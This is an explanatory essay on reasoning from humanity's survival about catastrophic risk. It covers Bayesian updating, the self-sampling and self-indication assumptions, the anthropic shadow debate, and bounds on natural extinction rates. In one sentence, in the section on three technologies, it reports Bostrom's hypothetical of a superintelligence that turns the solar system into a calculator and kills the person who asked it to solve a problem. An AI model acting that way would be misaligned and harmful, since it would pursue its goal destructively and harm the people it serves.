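# What Our Survival Implies About Future Catastrophic Technologies

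## What it means to condition on survival

Survival-conditioned inference means estimating what is probable given that humanity has survived so far, or assuming that it will continue to survive. Researchers who study the largest dangers need it because every record of past danger, whether of asteroid craters or of nuclear false alarms, comes from a history in which someone survived to read it. The inference matters most for omnicidal events, which would permanently end all observers on Earth, and therefore for technologies that might one day cause one. It is also easy to get wrong, and a small invented example shows where.

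### The device

Suppose people run a device once a year. They know that each run has the same chance of killing everyone, either 1% or 50%, and before the first run they think the two equally likely. After five runs, everyone is still alive. How worried should they be?

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief on new evidence, multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability which that hypothesis gave to what in fact happened, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. A 1% device spares everyone five times running with probability 0.99⁵, about 0.951. A 50% device does so with probability 0.5⁵, about 0.031. With even prior odds,

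$$P(\text{50\% device} \mid \text{five survived runs}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.031}{0.5 \times 0.031 + 0.5 \times 0.951} \approx 0.032$$

The dangerous hypothesis has fallen from 50% to about 3.2%. As a bettor would put it, survival counts about 30 to 1 against it.

Now suppose, without waiting to see, that the next five runs also go well. Putting ten survived runs into the formula lowers the probability of the dangerous hypothesis to about 0.1%. But nobody has run the device again or looked inside it, so there is no new evidence. The 0.1% applies only if people survive the next five runs, and the probability of that is 0.968 × 0.951 + 0.032 × 0.031, or about 92%. An engineer who announces today that the device is 99.9% certain to be the milder kind is counting runs that have not taken place and ignoring an 8% chance that everybody dies.

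So the case raises three separate questions: how dangerous the device is given survival so far, what is true in the futures where people survive, and how likely survival is. The answers differ more as the assumed period of survival gets longer.

| Further runs supposed survived | Probability of the 50% device, on that supposition | Probability, as of now, of surviving that many runs |
|---|---|---|
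| 0 | 3.2% | 100% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 97% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 92% |
| 20 | about 4 in 100 million | 79% |
| 100 | effectively zero | 35% |

If we assume we survive another century, we can effectively rule out the 50% device. But the chance of surviving that long is only about one in three, because even a 1% device has a 63% chance of killing everyone over a hundred runs.

"Probability" has two meanings here. The 1% and the 50% are chances, which are facts about the machine. Each is a possible value of its hazard rate, the chance of a catastrophe in a given period if none has happened yet, and surviving a run doesn't change that rate. The 3.2% is a credence, or degree of belief. The statistician Radford Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, describes such probabilities as both subjective, because they depend on the information a person has,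 and justified, because they follow from correct reasoning. After five survived runs, the right credence in dying on the sixth is about 2.6%, even though the machine's hazard rate is either 1% or 50%.

Normally, a person who knows the chance of an event should adopt it as their credence. Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Anthropic Bias*, stresses the exception that other relevant information can override a known chance, as when someone has already seen how a coin fell. It can also be reasonable to have a credence above zero when the chance is zero. Before the first atomic explosion, some people worried that it would ignite the atmosphere. As Bostrom (2002) points out in *Existential Risks*, this was physically impossible, so the chance was zero. But nobody could be sure of that at the time, so there was a risk given what they knew, and decisions have to be based on risk in that sense.

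### The firing squad

The calculation above assumed that survival is evidence. Some people doubt this, and the philosopher John Leslie illustrates the doubt with a story in which fifty expert marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. One reaction is that the misses are unsurprising, since the prisoner would otherwise not be alive to think about them. Leslie thinks that so many misses do need explaining, perhaps by blank cartridges or a plot to spare the prisoner.

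In Peter van Inwagen's version of the puzzle, which Bostrom discusses at length, you must draw one straw from a bundle of 1,048,576. Unless you draw the shortest, you die at once, before you can learn that you failed. You draw the shortest and survive. Suppose you had thought there was only a one-in-a-thousand chance that a secret friend had rigged the draw to save you. Your survival is certain if the draw was rigged and has a probability of less than one in a million if it was fair, so by Bayes' rule the probability of rigging rises to about 99.9%. If your prior for rigging had been one in a million, it would rise only to about 50%. Erik Carlson and Erik Olsson raised this point against van Inwagen, and Bostrom grants it. A low prior limits how confident you should be that the draw was rigged, but your survival is still evidence that it was.

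Any observer will see survival under every hypothesis, but the hypotheses differ in how likely it is that there will be an observer. Shrugging off survival as uninformative ignores that difference. If you did this with the device, you would assign the evidence a probability of one under both hypotheses and stay at 50%, whether you had survived five runs or five thousand.

Carlson and Olsson make the subtler objection that the prisoner existed before the shots and could have listed survival among the possible outcomes, whereas nobody existed beforehand to wonder whether a universe would permit life. Bostrom answers with a variant in which a person has been unconscious since the beginning of time, and an automaton wakes her only if it happens to pick the shortest straw. He still thinks she should find her waking surprising, though he admits that the case is less obvious. The objection hardly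 applies to the device, because the people who survive the fifth run existed before the first.

Shrugging off one's survival makes more sense when there are many firing squads. If a million prisoners face a million squads, a few lucky survivors may be what one should expect, and a survivor who knows this has less reason to suspect a plot.

### Selection effects

A selection effect is a limit on what data can reach you. Bostrom's example, which he credits to the astronomer Arthur Eddington, is a catch of a hundred fish, all more than six inches long. The catch is no evidence that the pond lacks small fish if small fish slip through the net. In an observation selection effect, the limit comes from the observer's own existence. The fact that intelligent life arose on Earth does not show that it arises easily, because any beings who ask the question will find that it arose where they are. Even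 polling every civilization in the cosmos would not help, because all of them would report that life had evolved on their planet.

Bostrom adds that life on Earth fails to favor either "life is common" or "life is rare" only if both hypotheses make it likely that life arose somewhere. A hypothesis on which the whole cosmos would probably be empty does become less credible when someone exists to observe it. The same reasoning applies to the device on a single Earth. The 50% hypothesis gave a 97% chance that nobody would be around after five runs, so the fact that somebody is around counts against it.

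The matter changes if there are many Earths. With a thousand equally populous planets all running copies of the same device, about 951 would still have people after five runs if the device is the 1% kind, and about 31 would if it is the 50% kind. There are survivors either way, so an inhabitant of one of these planets must decide how to treat the fact that she is among them before she can draw any conclusion, and that requires a different sort of evidence.

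### Reasoning about which observer you are

Self-locating evidence, which philosophers also call indexical evidence, is information about who, where or when one is in the world. "I am on a planet that survived" is self-locating because it places the speaker in the world, while "There are survivors on some planet" only describes the world. Three rules for handling such evidence come up often in this field.

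**The self-sampling assumption (SSA)** is the rule that you should reason as if you were a random sample from your reference class, which is whatever set of observers you treat yourself as drawn from. Bostrom's example is a dungeon with one prisoner in each of a hundred cells, ninety of them blue on the outside and ten red. A prisoner who knows only this should be 90% confident that her cell is blue. If all the prisoners bet on blue, ninety of them win, compared with about fifty if they toss coins.

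**The strong self-sampling assumption (SSSA)** applies the same rule to observer-moments, each of which is one observer during one short stretch of time. Suppose the only person who ever exists is a man with severe amnesia, who spends two hours in Room 1 and then one hour in Room 2. At any moment, his credence that he is in Room 1 should be two-thirds. Anders Sandberg's *Observer selection effects* applies this kind of reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider. Before it started up in 2008, some people feared that its collisions might destroy the Earth. Sandberg warns that we might just have been lucky so far, since nobody would be around to report it if the Earth had been destroyed. But if the collider has a working life of twenty years and we are 35% of the way through it, that is some evidence of safety, because in a very dangerous world we should expect to find ourselves nearer the start.

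**The self-indication assumption (SIA)** is the rule that you should treat your own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Bostrom uses the example of a machine that tosses a fair coin in an otherwise empty world. On tails it makes one man, with a black beard. On heads it makes two, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. You wake in the dark. By SSA alone, your credence in tails is one-half. When the lights come on and you see that your beard is black, it rises to two-thirds, because a black beard was certain on tails but had a one-half chance on heads. If you add SIA, your credence in tails starts at one-third, because heads makes twice as many people, and seeing the black beard raises it to one-half.

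In the example of the thousand planets, the probability that the device is deadly depends on which rule you use. Under SSA, the reference class could be everyone who was alive at the first run. About 95% of that class survives if the device is mild and 3% if it is deadly, so finding that you survived lowers the probability that it is deadly from 50% to 3.2%, just as on a single Earth. If the class instead includes only people alive after the fifth run, every member is a survivor on either hypothesis, so your five years of survival are not evidence either way and the probability stays at 50%. Adding SIA restores the 3.2% with either class, because SIA weights each hypothesis by the number of people it contains. Neal proves that the answer depends on the reference class under SSA alone, but not under SSA and SIA together, as long as the class includes everyone who could have had your evidence.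 The dispute over the "anthropic shadow" is about whether counting only survivors makes the historical record look safer than it was.

That seems to favor SIA, but SIA also has an awkward consequence. Suppose two cosmological theories fit the ordinary evidence equally well, but one implies that the universe contains about ten trillion intelligent species and the other about ten. Anyone who accepts SIA must consider the first theory a trillion times more likely, and keep believing it despite nearly any experimental evidence against it. Bostrom rejects SIA for this reason. He replaces SSA with SSSA, and lets the reference class vary between observer-moments. Neal replies that the objection is persuasive only when the theories differ in the size of the universe, where he thinks intuition is a poor guide. If they differ in how densely observers fill a universe of fixed size, he thinks the SIA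 answer is correct. He proposes dropping both SSA and SIA and conditioning on everything one knows, including every memory, by asking how probable each theory makes it that someone with exactly those memories exists. This usually gives the same numbers as combining SSA with SIA.

In *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, Marc Burock (2025) criticizes anthropic reasoning as a whole. He starts from another of Leslie's stories, in which three people receive emeralds in one century and five thousand receive them in a later one. If you hold an emerald and do not know the date, the probability under SSA that you live in the later century is 5000/5003. Burock replaces the people with green balls and gets the same fraction. He argues that the puzzle is how to assign probabilities when nobody has said how the sample was drawn, which statisticians have studied for decades and which has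 nothing to do with observers. In one of his examples, a forest has a single pack of either five or ten wolves. If someone has promised to show you a wolf whatever the pack's size, you learn nothing about that size from seeing one.

He is right that the form of the inference is general, and the wolf example is a good test to apply to the device. Survival on a single Earth is informative because nobody guaranteed that there would be survivors to show, and we can say so without any doctrine about observers. Bostrom does not need a mechanism that assigns people to cells, since the prisoners' ignorance is enough to fix the 90%. The rules cause trouble in a narrower set of cases. Bostrom himself notes that the paradoxes come from hypotheses that differ in the total number of observers, as hypotheses about human extinction always do.

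### Three technologies, and how they came into it

Engineered biology is the deliberate alteration or design of organisms, and the fear is that it could produce a pathogen that spreads unnoticed and then kills most of those it infects. In describing this danger in 2002, Bostrom pointed to Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice and accidentally produced a mousepox strain that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. Molecular nanotechnology is the still hypothetical building of machines molecule by molecule. Bostrom wrote that its mature form would allow bacteria-sized robots that copy themselves and feed on dirt or other organic matter, and that a malicious owner could use them to destroy the biosphere. Superintelligence is an artificial system far more capable than any human in nearly every intellectual task. Bostrom worried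 about a mistake in its goals. In his example, a superintelligence told to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculator and kills the person who asked. He tentatively ranked misuse of nanotechnology first among the ways humanity could suddenly go extinct, superintelligence fourth and an engineered pathogen fifth.

Leslie had discussed such dangers alongside observer reasoning in *The End of the World* (1996). He surveys ways humanity might die out and presents an argument, which he credits to the physicist Brandon Carter, that our birth rank among all humans should make us expect extinction sooner. Bostrom credits Leslie's survey and describes two ways to estimate the danger. The direct way is to assign probabilities to the ways each technology might fail. The other is to reason from general facts, such as the absence of visible aliens or our position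 among observers, which do not require guesses about how nanotechnology will develop.

Bostrom also warns that most Earth-like planets may lose their life before intelligence appears, and we would still find ourselves on one that did not, so "our past success provides no ground for expecting success in the future." This is too strong for the device on a single Earth, where five survived runs count 30 to 1 against the deadly hypothesis. It fits the case of the thousand planets, if one counts only survivors and does not use SIA. The three technologies raise a simpler problem too, because when Bostrom wrote, nobody had yet run any of them in the forms he feared.

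## Whether our survival hides past danger

Unlike those technologies, natural hazards have a long record. Geologists date past eruptions and measure old craters to estimate how often to expect new ones. But the record comes from a planet on which nothing has killed everyone. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued that this makes the estimates too low. They use "anthropic shadow" to mean the catastrophes that we cannot find in our past because they would have prevented our existence. If they are right, asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and nearby supernovae threaten us more than their traces suggest, and the error is largest for the deadliest events. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) replies that the shadow should have essentially no effect on our estimates of these risks.

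### The factor of 5.5

The 2010 model divides the past into periods of equal length. In each period, a supervolcano erupts with probability P, and life survives an eruption with probability Q. In the main example, P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1.

Imagine a million planets going through one such period. Half of them, 500,000, have no eruption. Of the other 500,000, only 50,000 survive. That leaves 550,000 planets with inhabitants, and 50,000 of these have an eruption in their record, or one in eleven. More generally, if p and q are the actual values of P and Q, a planet has an eruption and survives it with probability pq, and has no eruption with probability 1 − p. The frequency of eruptions among the survivors is therefore

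$$p_0 = \frac{pq}{1 - p + pq} = \frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 + 0.05} = \frac{1}{11}$$

The real chance of an eruption, one-half, is 5.5 times the frequency that a typical survivor sees. Ćirković and colleagues use this ratio to measure how much survivors underestimate the risk, and it grows as eruptions get deadlier.

| Chance Q of surviving an eruption | Frequency among survivors when P = 0.5 | Ratio of P to that frequency |
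|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 47% | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 5.5 |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 50.5 |

The ratio is also larger for rarer events. If P is only 1% and Q is 0.1, it is about 9.9.

Thomas accepts this algebra, although he finds it hard to tell exactly what Ćirković and colleagues want to conclude from it. Someone who could watch all million planets, and who knew that P was 0.5 on each, would see that the survivors' records understate P. But the calculation starts from a known value of P, whereas a geologist on a surviving planet knows the frequency in her own record and wants to infer P. It is not obvious that she should multiply that frequency by anything.

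### A record of 110 periods

Thomas imagines an Earthling called Jack, who lives after a long series of such periods. Jack knows Q and wants to estimate P. Suppose Q is 0.1 and Jack finds ten eruptions in 110 periods, none of them fatal. He could use the observed frequency, one in eleven, as his estimate of P, or he could apply the correction and conclude that P is one-half.

For any value p, the probability of getting exactly this record is

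$$\binom{110}{10}(pq)^{10}(1-p)^{100}$$

To compare two values of p, Jack divides one probability by the other. The binomial coefficient, which counts the possible orders of the eruptions, is the same for both values and cancels, and so does q¹⁰. What remains is

$$\frac{(1/11)^{10}\,(10/11)^{100}}{(1/2)^{110}} \approx 3.6 \times 10^{18}$$

The record favors P = 1/11 over P = 1/2 by more than three billion billion to one. Unless Jack began with an enormous bias toward P = 1/2, he should use the observed frequency as his estimate of P.

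Ćirković and colleagues noticed a real effect, and splitting this number into two parts helps to show it. The first part is the fact that life came through all 110 periods. The chance of that is about 1 in 12,000 if P is 1/11, and 0.55¹¹⁰, or about 3 in 10²⁹, if P is 1/2. The second part is the number of eruptions in the record, given that life came through. Survivors should find ten eruptions on average if P is 1/2, which is what Jack found, but only about one if P is 1/11.

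| Evidence | Which value it favors | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| No fatal eruption in 110 periods | P = 1/11 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ to 1 |
| Ten eruptions, given no fatal one | P = 1/2 | 840,000 to 1 |
| Both together | P = 1/11 | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ to 1 |

The correction uses only the middle row. Thomas compares this to base-rate neglect, as when a doctor takes a negative test as proof that a patient is healthy, even though the patient was almost certainly ill before the test. The ten eruptions raise Jack's estimate, but from a very low starting point, because 110 periods of survival had already led him to expect hardly any eruptions.

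He would reach the same answer if he learned the facts in the opposite order. If he first heard that there were ten eruptions in 110 periods, he would put P near 1/11. He would then hear that life survived all ten, which had a probability of 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. That is extremely lucky, but equally so for every value of P, because P affects how many eruptions occur and not the chance that each one kills. So his estimate would not change.

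### From a coin to a planet

This calculation assumes that Jack can treat his planet's survival as ordinary evidence, which a defender of the shadow will deny. Thomas responds with a series of cases, starting with one that nobody disputes and changing one detail at a time.

Suppose Jacob flips a coin many times and 40% of the flips land heads. He should become confident that the chance of heads is about 40%. Now suppose his dog, Gemma, barks with a known probability each time she sees heads, but stays quiet throughout. Her silence would suggest few heads to someone in the next room, but Jacob has counted the heads, so he learns nothing more about the coin from it. The heads correspond to eruptions and the barks to fatal eruptions.

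Jill, a contemporary of Jack's, studies the Earth's record from Mars, where no volcano threatens anyone. She might well have found that a fatal eruption had ended life on Earth long ago. Thomas thinks she should reason about eruptions just as Jacob reasons about heads. This comparison has to account for the fact that a fatal eruption, unlike a bark, changes how many people ever exist.

Suppose Jacob has forgotten who he is and thinks he might be anybody in the world. He is unsure whether the world contains ten people or a hundred. Learning that he is Jacob favors the smaller world by about ten to one, because he had a one-in-ten chance of being Jacob there and a one-in-a-hundred chance in the larger one. So if the coin affects the population size, learning his name changes his credence in heads, and he cannot match that credence to the known chance both before and after.

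Thomas would match credence to the coin's chance after learning one's name, because people already know who they are when they reason about coins. He is not much concerned with what someone without that knowledge should think. He expects this choice to be controversial and notes that earlier papers on the anthropic shadow do not discuss it. An alternative is to adopt the self-indication assumption (SIA), which favors hypotheses with larger populations and so offsets the effect of learning one's name.

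The last step extends the conclusion from Jill to Jack. Thomas supposes that they know nearly all the same things: how eruptions work, the value of Q, the whole history of the Earth and Mars, that both of them exist, and that each is one of the two. All Jack has left to learn is that he is Jack. There are two candidates whatever the value of P, and no reason to favor either, so learning which one he is gives him no evidence about P. Jack should therefore trust the record if Jill should.

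One objection is that Jack can be certain without looking that no fatal eruption has occurred, whereas Jill has to check. Thomas replies that Jack is certain only because he knows he lives on Earth, which he had to find out. Anyone who rejects this argument has to hold that the fact that people still exist on Earth after 110 periods is evidence about volcanoes for a Martian, but not for the people themselves.

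### Eruptions that nobody survives

Ćirković and colleagues make their strongest claim about events that would certainly extinguish humanity, for which "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates." In the model, Q is zero for such events. The survivors' record will then show no eruptions whether the chance per period is 1% or 90%, so the middle row of the table above disappears and Jack learns nothing new by counting eruptions.

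He still knows that 110 periods have passed. A planet gets through them with probability (1 − p)¹¹⁰, which is about 33% if the chance of an eruption is 1% per period, and less than one in 10³³ if it is one-half. If the chance were above about 2.7%, the probability that life would have ended by now would be more than 95%. The survival of life therefore sets an upper limit on the danger, but it doesn't show how far below that limit the true value lies. An estimate of exactly zero will probably be too low. Thomas points out that this doesn't depend on observers, because it also applies to a coin that has landed tails a thousand times in a row.

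The shadow gets much of its appeal from the previous section's fishing net, which lets small fish slip through. Thomas changes the story by supposing that someone who knew the pond designed the net to catch every fish in it. The wide holes are then strong evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though the net could not have caught one. In the original story the holes were uninformative because nobody chose them with this pond in mind. So the limit on the catch is informative when it depends on what is in the water. On a single Earth, the corresponding limit is whether anybody is around after 110 periods, which depends on how often fatal eruptions occur.

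Survivorship bias, the error of treating survivors as typical, works in the same way. If a researcher looks for ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, he learns nothing about the diet from none of them having died of a heart attack at sixty, because he would have found ten such people even if the diet were bad for the heart. If he had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached a hundred, he would have strong evidence for it. The same reasoning applies to the promised wolf in Burock's example.

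### Catastrophes on the scale of the cosmos

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) had already applied selection effects to events that could destroy a planet or much more. Some people had feared that a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, might create a black hole or a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that converts ordinary matter into more of itself. They also feared it might trigger vacuum decay, a change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The usual reassurance is that cosmic rays cause more violent collisions all the time, and the Earth is still here.

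Tegmark and Bostrom replied that the Earth's survival proves nothing by itself. They argued that even if such events sterilized the average cosmic neighborhood every 10,000 years, we would still find ourselves on a lucky planet. They therefore looked for evidence that this selection effect could not distort. The other planets of the solar system have lasted 4.6 billion years without turning into black holes or strange matter, and we could have seen it if one had. Very old stars supply similar evidence.

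This test does not work for vacuum decay, because we would see it destroy another place only when it reached us. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were frequent, few regions of space would stay intact that long, and most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier. They took an existing estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each date and multiplied it by $e^{-t/\tau}$, the probability that a region stays intact until time t if catastrophes come once every τ years on average. They then calculated the probability that an observer's planet would form as late as ours, and ruled out the values of τ that made it too low.

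Thomas thinks the detour is unnecessary. We know that no vacuum decay reached us in the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang, and the probability of that is $e^{-13.7/\tau}$, with τ in billions of years. Setting this probability to 5% gives a minimum for τ of about 4.5 billion years. The same formula gives the other two values in the last column below.

| Confidence | Minimum average time between catastrophes, from the Earth's formation date | The same, from survival alone |
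|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.5 billion years | about 4.5 billion years |
| 99% | 1.6 billion years | about 3.0 billion years |
| 99.9% | 1.1 billion years | about 2.0 billion years |

The results of the two methods differ by a factor of less than two, and both put the annual risk below about one in a billion. They differ much more in principle, over whether life's long survival on Earth is enough to rule out a high risk. If a planet were sterilized every 10,000 years on average, the chance of life lasting four billion years there would be less than one in 10¹⁷⁰'⁰⁰⁰. Thomas would reject such a high rate on that ground alone, whereas Tegmark and Bostrom think they need the Earth's late formation to reject it.

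The physicist Adrian Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, found a different fault in the argument. If a danger, such as an asteroid impact, threatens planets only once they have formed, then a planet's chance of lasting 4.6 billion years is the same whenever it formed, and we can learn nothing about the danger from the date. The argument works only for catastrophes that can ruin a region before it has any planets. Vacuum decay plausibly qualifies, but most of the other dangers on Tegmark and Bostrom's list do not. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes in the first version, and they use the formation date specifically to limit the estimated rate of vacuum decay.

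Kent also objected to their figure for colliders. Tegmark and Bostrom assumed that nature triggers such events at least a thousand times as often as accelerators do. They therefore put the accelerator risk below one in a trillion a year and called it reassuringly small. Kent replied that the ratio is only ten on the most cautious assumptions in the Brookhaven safety report. He also did not find even one in a trillion obviously acceptable for an event that would kill everyone alive and prevent all future generations.

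### The natural extinction rate of our species

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, asked how likely humans are to go extinct from natural causes, including unknown ones. They assumed a constant hazard rate μ per year, so a species has probability $e^{-\mu t}$ of lasting t years. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual risk were 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so they treat higher risks as almost certainly excluded. If it were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be about one in ten, so higher risks are only unlikely. If we instead use the two million years since the genus *Homo* appeared, the 1 in 87,000 limit becomes 1 in 870,000.

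These limits cover only hazards that have stayed constant or shrunk since our ancestors' time. The same worry about observers also applies to them. A species can't estimate its extinction rate until it has language, writing and some science, and if these take a long time to develop, any species that makes the estimate will already have survived a long time. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues call this stage "observerhood" and recalculated the limits under four different assumptions about how a species reaches it.

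In the simplest version, humans become observers through a single lucky step that could happen at any time. The correction then grows as the step becomes less likely, but it never becomes large.

| How improbable our survival must be before we exclude a risk | Limit on annual risk, uncorrected | Limit with the largest possible correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 87,000 | about 1 in 53,000 |
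| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 43,000 | about 1 in 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 14,000 | about 1 in 12,000 |

The correction stays small because species that survive a high extinction rate long enough to become observers usually do so early. If the extinction rate is one in a thousand per year and becoming observers takes a million years on average, hardly any species will make it, but those that do will typically take about a thousand years. Their scientists will therefore find a record about a thousand years long. Ours is 200,000 years long, so a high extinction rate still explains it poorly.

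The result is different if observerhood always takes a fixed time. If it takes 190,000 years, the corrected calculation counts only the last 10,000 years as evidence, and the 1-in-10 limit weakens from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 4,300. If it takes the full 200,000 years, our past survival provides no evidence about the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this model implausible because nearly every biological and cultural process involves some chance.

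Thomas argues that even the fixed-time model needs no correction. The corrected calculation takes it as given that humans lasted long enough to become observers, and then asks what the rest of the record adds. But lasting that long is itself evidence of a low extinction rate, and the calculation leaves it out. What we know is that humans are still alive now and became observers before now. The probability of this is

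$$P(\text{alive now and already observers}) = e^{-\mu t} \times P(\text{observers by now} \mid \text{alive now})$$

The second factor depends on how observers develop and not on μ, so it cancels in any comparison between extinction rates, and all the uncorrected limits still hold. In Jack and Jill's terms, a Martian who learned that humans had lasted 200,000 years and developed science in that time would use the uncorrected formula, and humans should do the same.

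In practice the two sides nearly agree, since Snyder-Beattie and colleagues expect the bias to be small and Thomas says it is zero. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also found their limits consistent with evidence from outside our own history, namely the extinction rates of mammals, the lifespans of other hominin species and the frequency of mass extinctions. A mammal species that died out without descendants is part of the record whether or not humans appeared later, so our survival distorts these figures much less.

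### Counting observers in different ways

Thomas's argument depends on matching one's credence to known chances. Some people who study self-locating evidence would start from a different principle, so it is worth testing whether the result also holds under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), first alone and then together with SIA.

Suppose a planet faces one great danger, which has either a 90% or a 10% chance of killing everyone. The two possibilities are equally likely at the start. A billion people live before the danger, and if life survives, another billion live after it. You find that you live after it. How likely is it that the chance of extinction was 90%?

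Suppose first that this is the only inhabited planet, and that the reference class includes everyone who ever lives. If the danger was of the 90% kind, the planet had a 10% chance of surviving. Half of the people on a surviving planet live after the danger, so the probability of finding yourself among them was 5%. If the danger was of the 10% kind, that probability was 45%. This favors the milder danger by nine to one, so your credence in the 90% kind should fall from 50% to 10%.

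If you add SIA, you begin with a credence of about 37% in the 90% kind, because on average fewer people exist if the danger is severe. Finding yourself after the danger then lowers your credence less, and it again ends at 10%. The two rules give the same answer from different starting points because every possibility left at the end contains the same two billion people. Even a reference class of only people who live after the danger gives 10% here, because a severe danger has a 90% chance of leaving that class empty.

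With very many inhabited planets, all facing the same kind of danger, the rules come apart.

| Rule | One inhabited planet | Very many inhabited planets |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, class of everyone who ever lives | 10% | 16% |
| SSA, class of people living after the danger | 10% | 50% |
| SSA together with SIA | 10% | 10% |

*Credence that the danger was of the 90% kind, for someone who lives after it.*

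The 16% in the top row is higher than 10% because SSA with a broad class lowers the probability of the milder danger, which would allow so many people to exist after it. This is the doomsday argument in another form, and it doesn't depend on anything missing from the historical record. Only the 50% in the middle row reproduces the anthropic shadow. Under the rule used there, survival is not evidence, as with the thousand planets of the previous section. If Jack reasons this way, he has to drop the top row of his own table, but the odds of 840,000 to one in favor of P = 1/2 remain.

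So the shadow occurs only if there are many inhabited planets and the reference class contains only people at the same point in their planet's history. If P is 1/2, only about 3 in 10²⁹ planets survive 110 periods. With fewer than 10²⁸ planets, probably none would survive that long, and Jack's existence would again be evidence against P = 1/2.

The narrow class is harder to defend. In the example, everyone lives either before or after the danger, but there is no single way to match stages across real planets. People at our stage might be those who live 4.5 billion years after their planet formed, or 100,000 years after their ancestors began to speak, and these choices can give different answers about the same volcano. Bostrom argues in *Anthropic Bias* that this kind of argument is scientifically respectable only if its conclusion holds under reasonable changes of reference class. He rejects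 the doomsday argument by this standard, which seems to count equally against the anthropic shadow he later helped propose.

### Deciding before the danger

A simpler defense of the anthropic shadow is that nobody can observe their own non-existence, so perhaps one should treat survival as certain under every hypothesis, however many planets there are. This rule causes problems when people have to make decisions.

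Suppose there are two versions of the earlier device, one with a 1% chance of killing everyone per run and the other with a 50% chance, and nothing to tell them apart. People pick one at random and survive five runs. They must do a sixth, but may switch machines first. By ordinary reasoning, they should keep the machine they have, since it has about a 2.6% chance of killing them and the other has about a 48% chance. Someone who thinks that survival carries no information considers the two machines equally dangerous, and would switch for a small payment. An outsider betting on who survives the sixth run would choose a group that kept its machine over one that switched.

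Planning in advance leads to the same conclusion. Before the first run, a woman decides what probability she will announce for the deadly kind if she is still alive after five runs. A friend on another planet will receive a reward that shrinks with the square of her error, whether or not she survives. Her best plan is to announce 3.2%, the figure Bayes' rule gives. The histories in which she dies early don't affect this plan, because she announces nothing in them. So even before the danger, when she has not yet been selected for survival, she would not want her later self to correct for a shadow.

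This argument is harder to apply to the distant past. The woman existed before the first run, but nobody existed before the first supervolcano to plan for their descendants. To apply the argument to geology, we have to imagine a planner who holds beliefs about the Earth before there is any life on it, and a defender of the shadow can refuse to imagine one.

The feeling that survivors cannot learn from survival is partly right. Suppose people can stop using the device whenever they like, and each run is worth a risk of up to 30%. The first run has a 25.5% chance of killing them, so they go ahead. If they keep surviving, the risk of the next run falls to about 17%, then 11%, then 7%. Each run they survive makes them more willing to continue. The only result that could persuade them to stop is the one that kills them, so if the device is deadly, they will never find out in time. Their best policy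 never changes, and in that sense the information is useless to them.

Their beliefs still change, though, and the change would affect their decisions if they faced slightly different choices. People who accept risks only up to 10% should refuse the first run. If somebody forces them through three runs and they survive, they should willingly do a fourth. With natural hazards, we are more like these people, since nobody chose to live through past eruptions and impacts. Finding many non-fatal eruptions can also raise the estimate of P and give people a reason for more caution while they are still alive.

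### What the defenders can still claim

The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *anthropic shadow* still gives the older view, presenting the underestimate as a fact and crediting the 2010 paper with a way to correct it. Burock's more recent criticism of anthropic reasoning in general is closer to Thomas's position, and it depends on how a sample was obtained.

The correction would be right in the following case. Suppose an astronomer has a catalog of a vast number of planets that share the same value of P. She discards all the dead ones and sends Jack the record of a survivor, which shows ten eruptions in 110 periods. Jack was going to receive a survivor's record whatever the value of P, so he learns nothing about P from the planet's survival. He should favor P = 1/2 by 840,000 to one, which is the answer the formula of Ćirković and colleagues gives. The dispute is over whether we come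 to know the Earth's record in the way Jack came to know this planet's.

A second claim also holds on Thomas's view. If hazard rates differ from planet to planet, observers will mostly live on planets with lower rates. A long calm on Earth is then good evidence that Earth is safe, but poor evidence that a typical planet is. Anyone who used our geological record to estimate how often catastrophes end life elsewhere would probably guess too low. But this selection effect does not make our own future more dangerous than our record suggests.

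The defenders' best case for applying the correction to our own risk starts with an infinite universe, where somebody has a record like ours whatever the value of P. The bare existence of such a person is then no evidence about P. To justify the correction, a defender must also ignore how common such people are, and she can give some reason for doing so. Suppose the survivors on very many planets, all facing the same danger, either the 90% or the 10% in the table above, must agree beforehand on what credence in the 90% danger to announce. If they want the smallest total error, summed over all survivors, they should announce 10%. If they want the smallest average error per survivor, they should announce 50%, because a case with few survivors then counts as much as a case with many. The second aim is coherent, but it is strange if each wrong announcement does its own harm, for example by leading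 a planet to neglect its defenses.

Thomas's model also makes one assumption that real geologists cannot, because Jack knows Q. If neither chance is known, the probability of Jack's record is proportional to

$$p^{10}(1-p)^{100} \times q^{10}$$

The two unknowns appear in separate factors, so if his initial views about them were independent, his estimate of P is the same as before and there is still no shadow. The second factor strongly favors high values of Q. Someone who began with no idea how deadly eruptions are, and treated every value of Q as equally likely, would think after ten harmless eruptions that the next one has about a one-in-twelve chance of ending life. With no eruptions in the record, that factor equals one for every value of Q. A long calm then shows that eruptions are rare, but not whether anyone would survive one.

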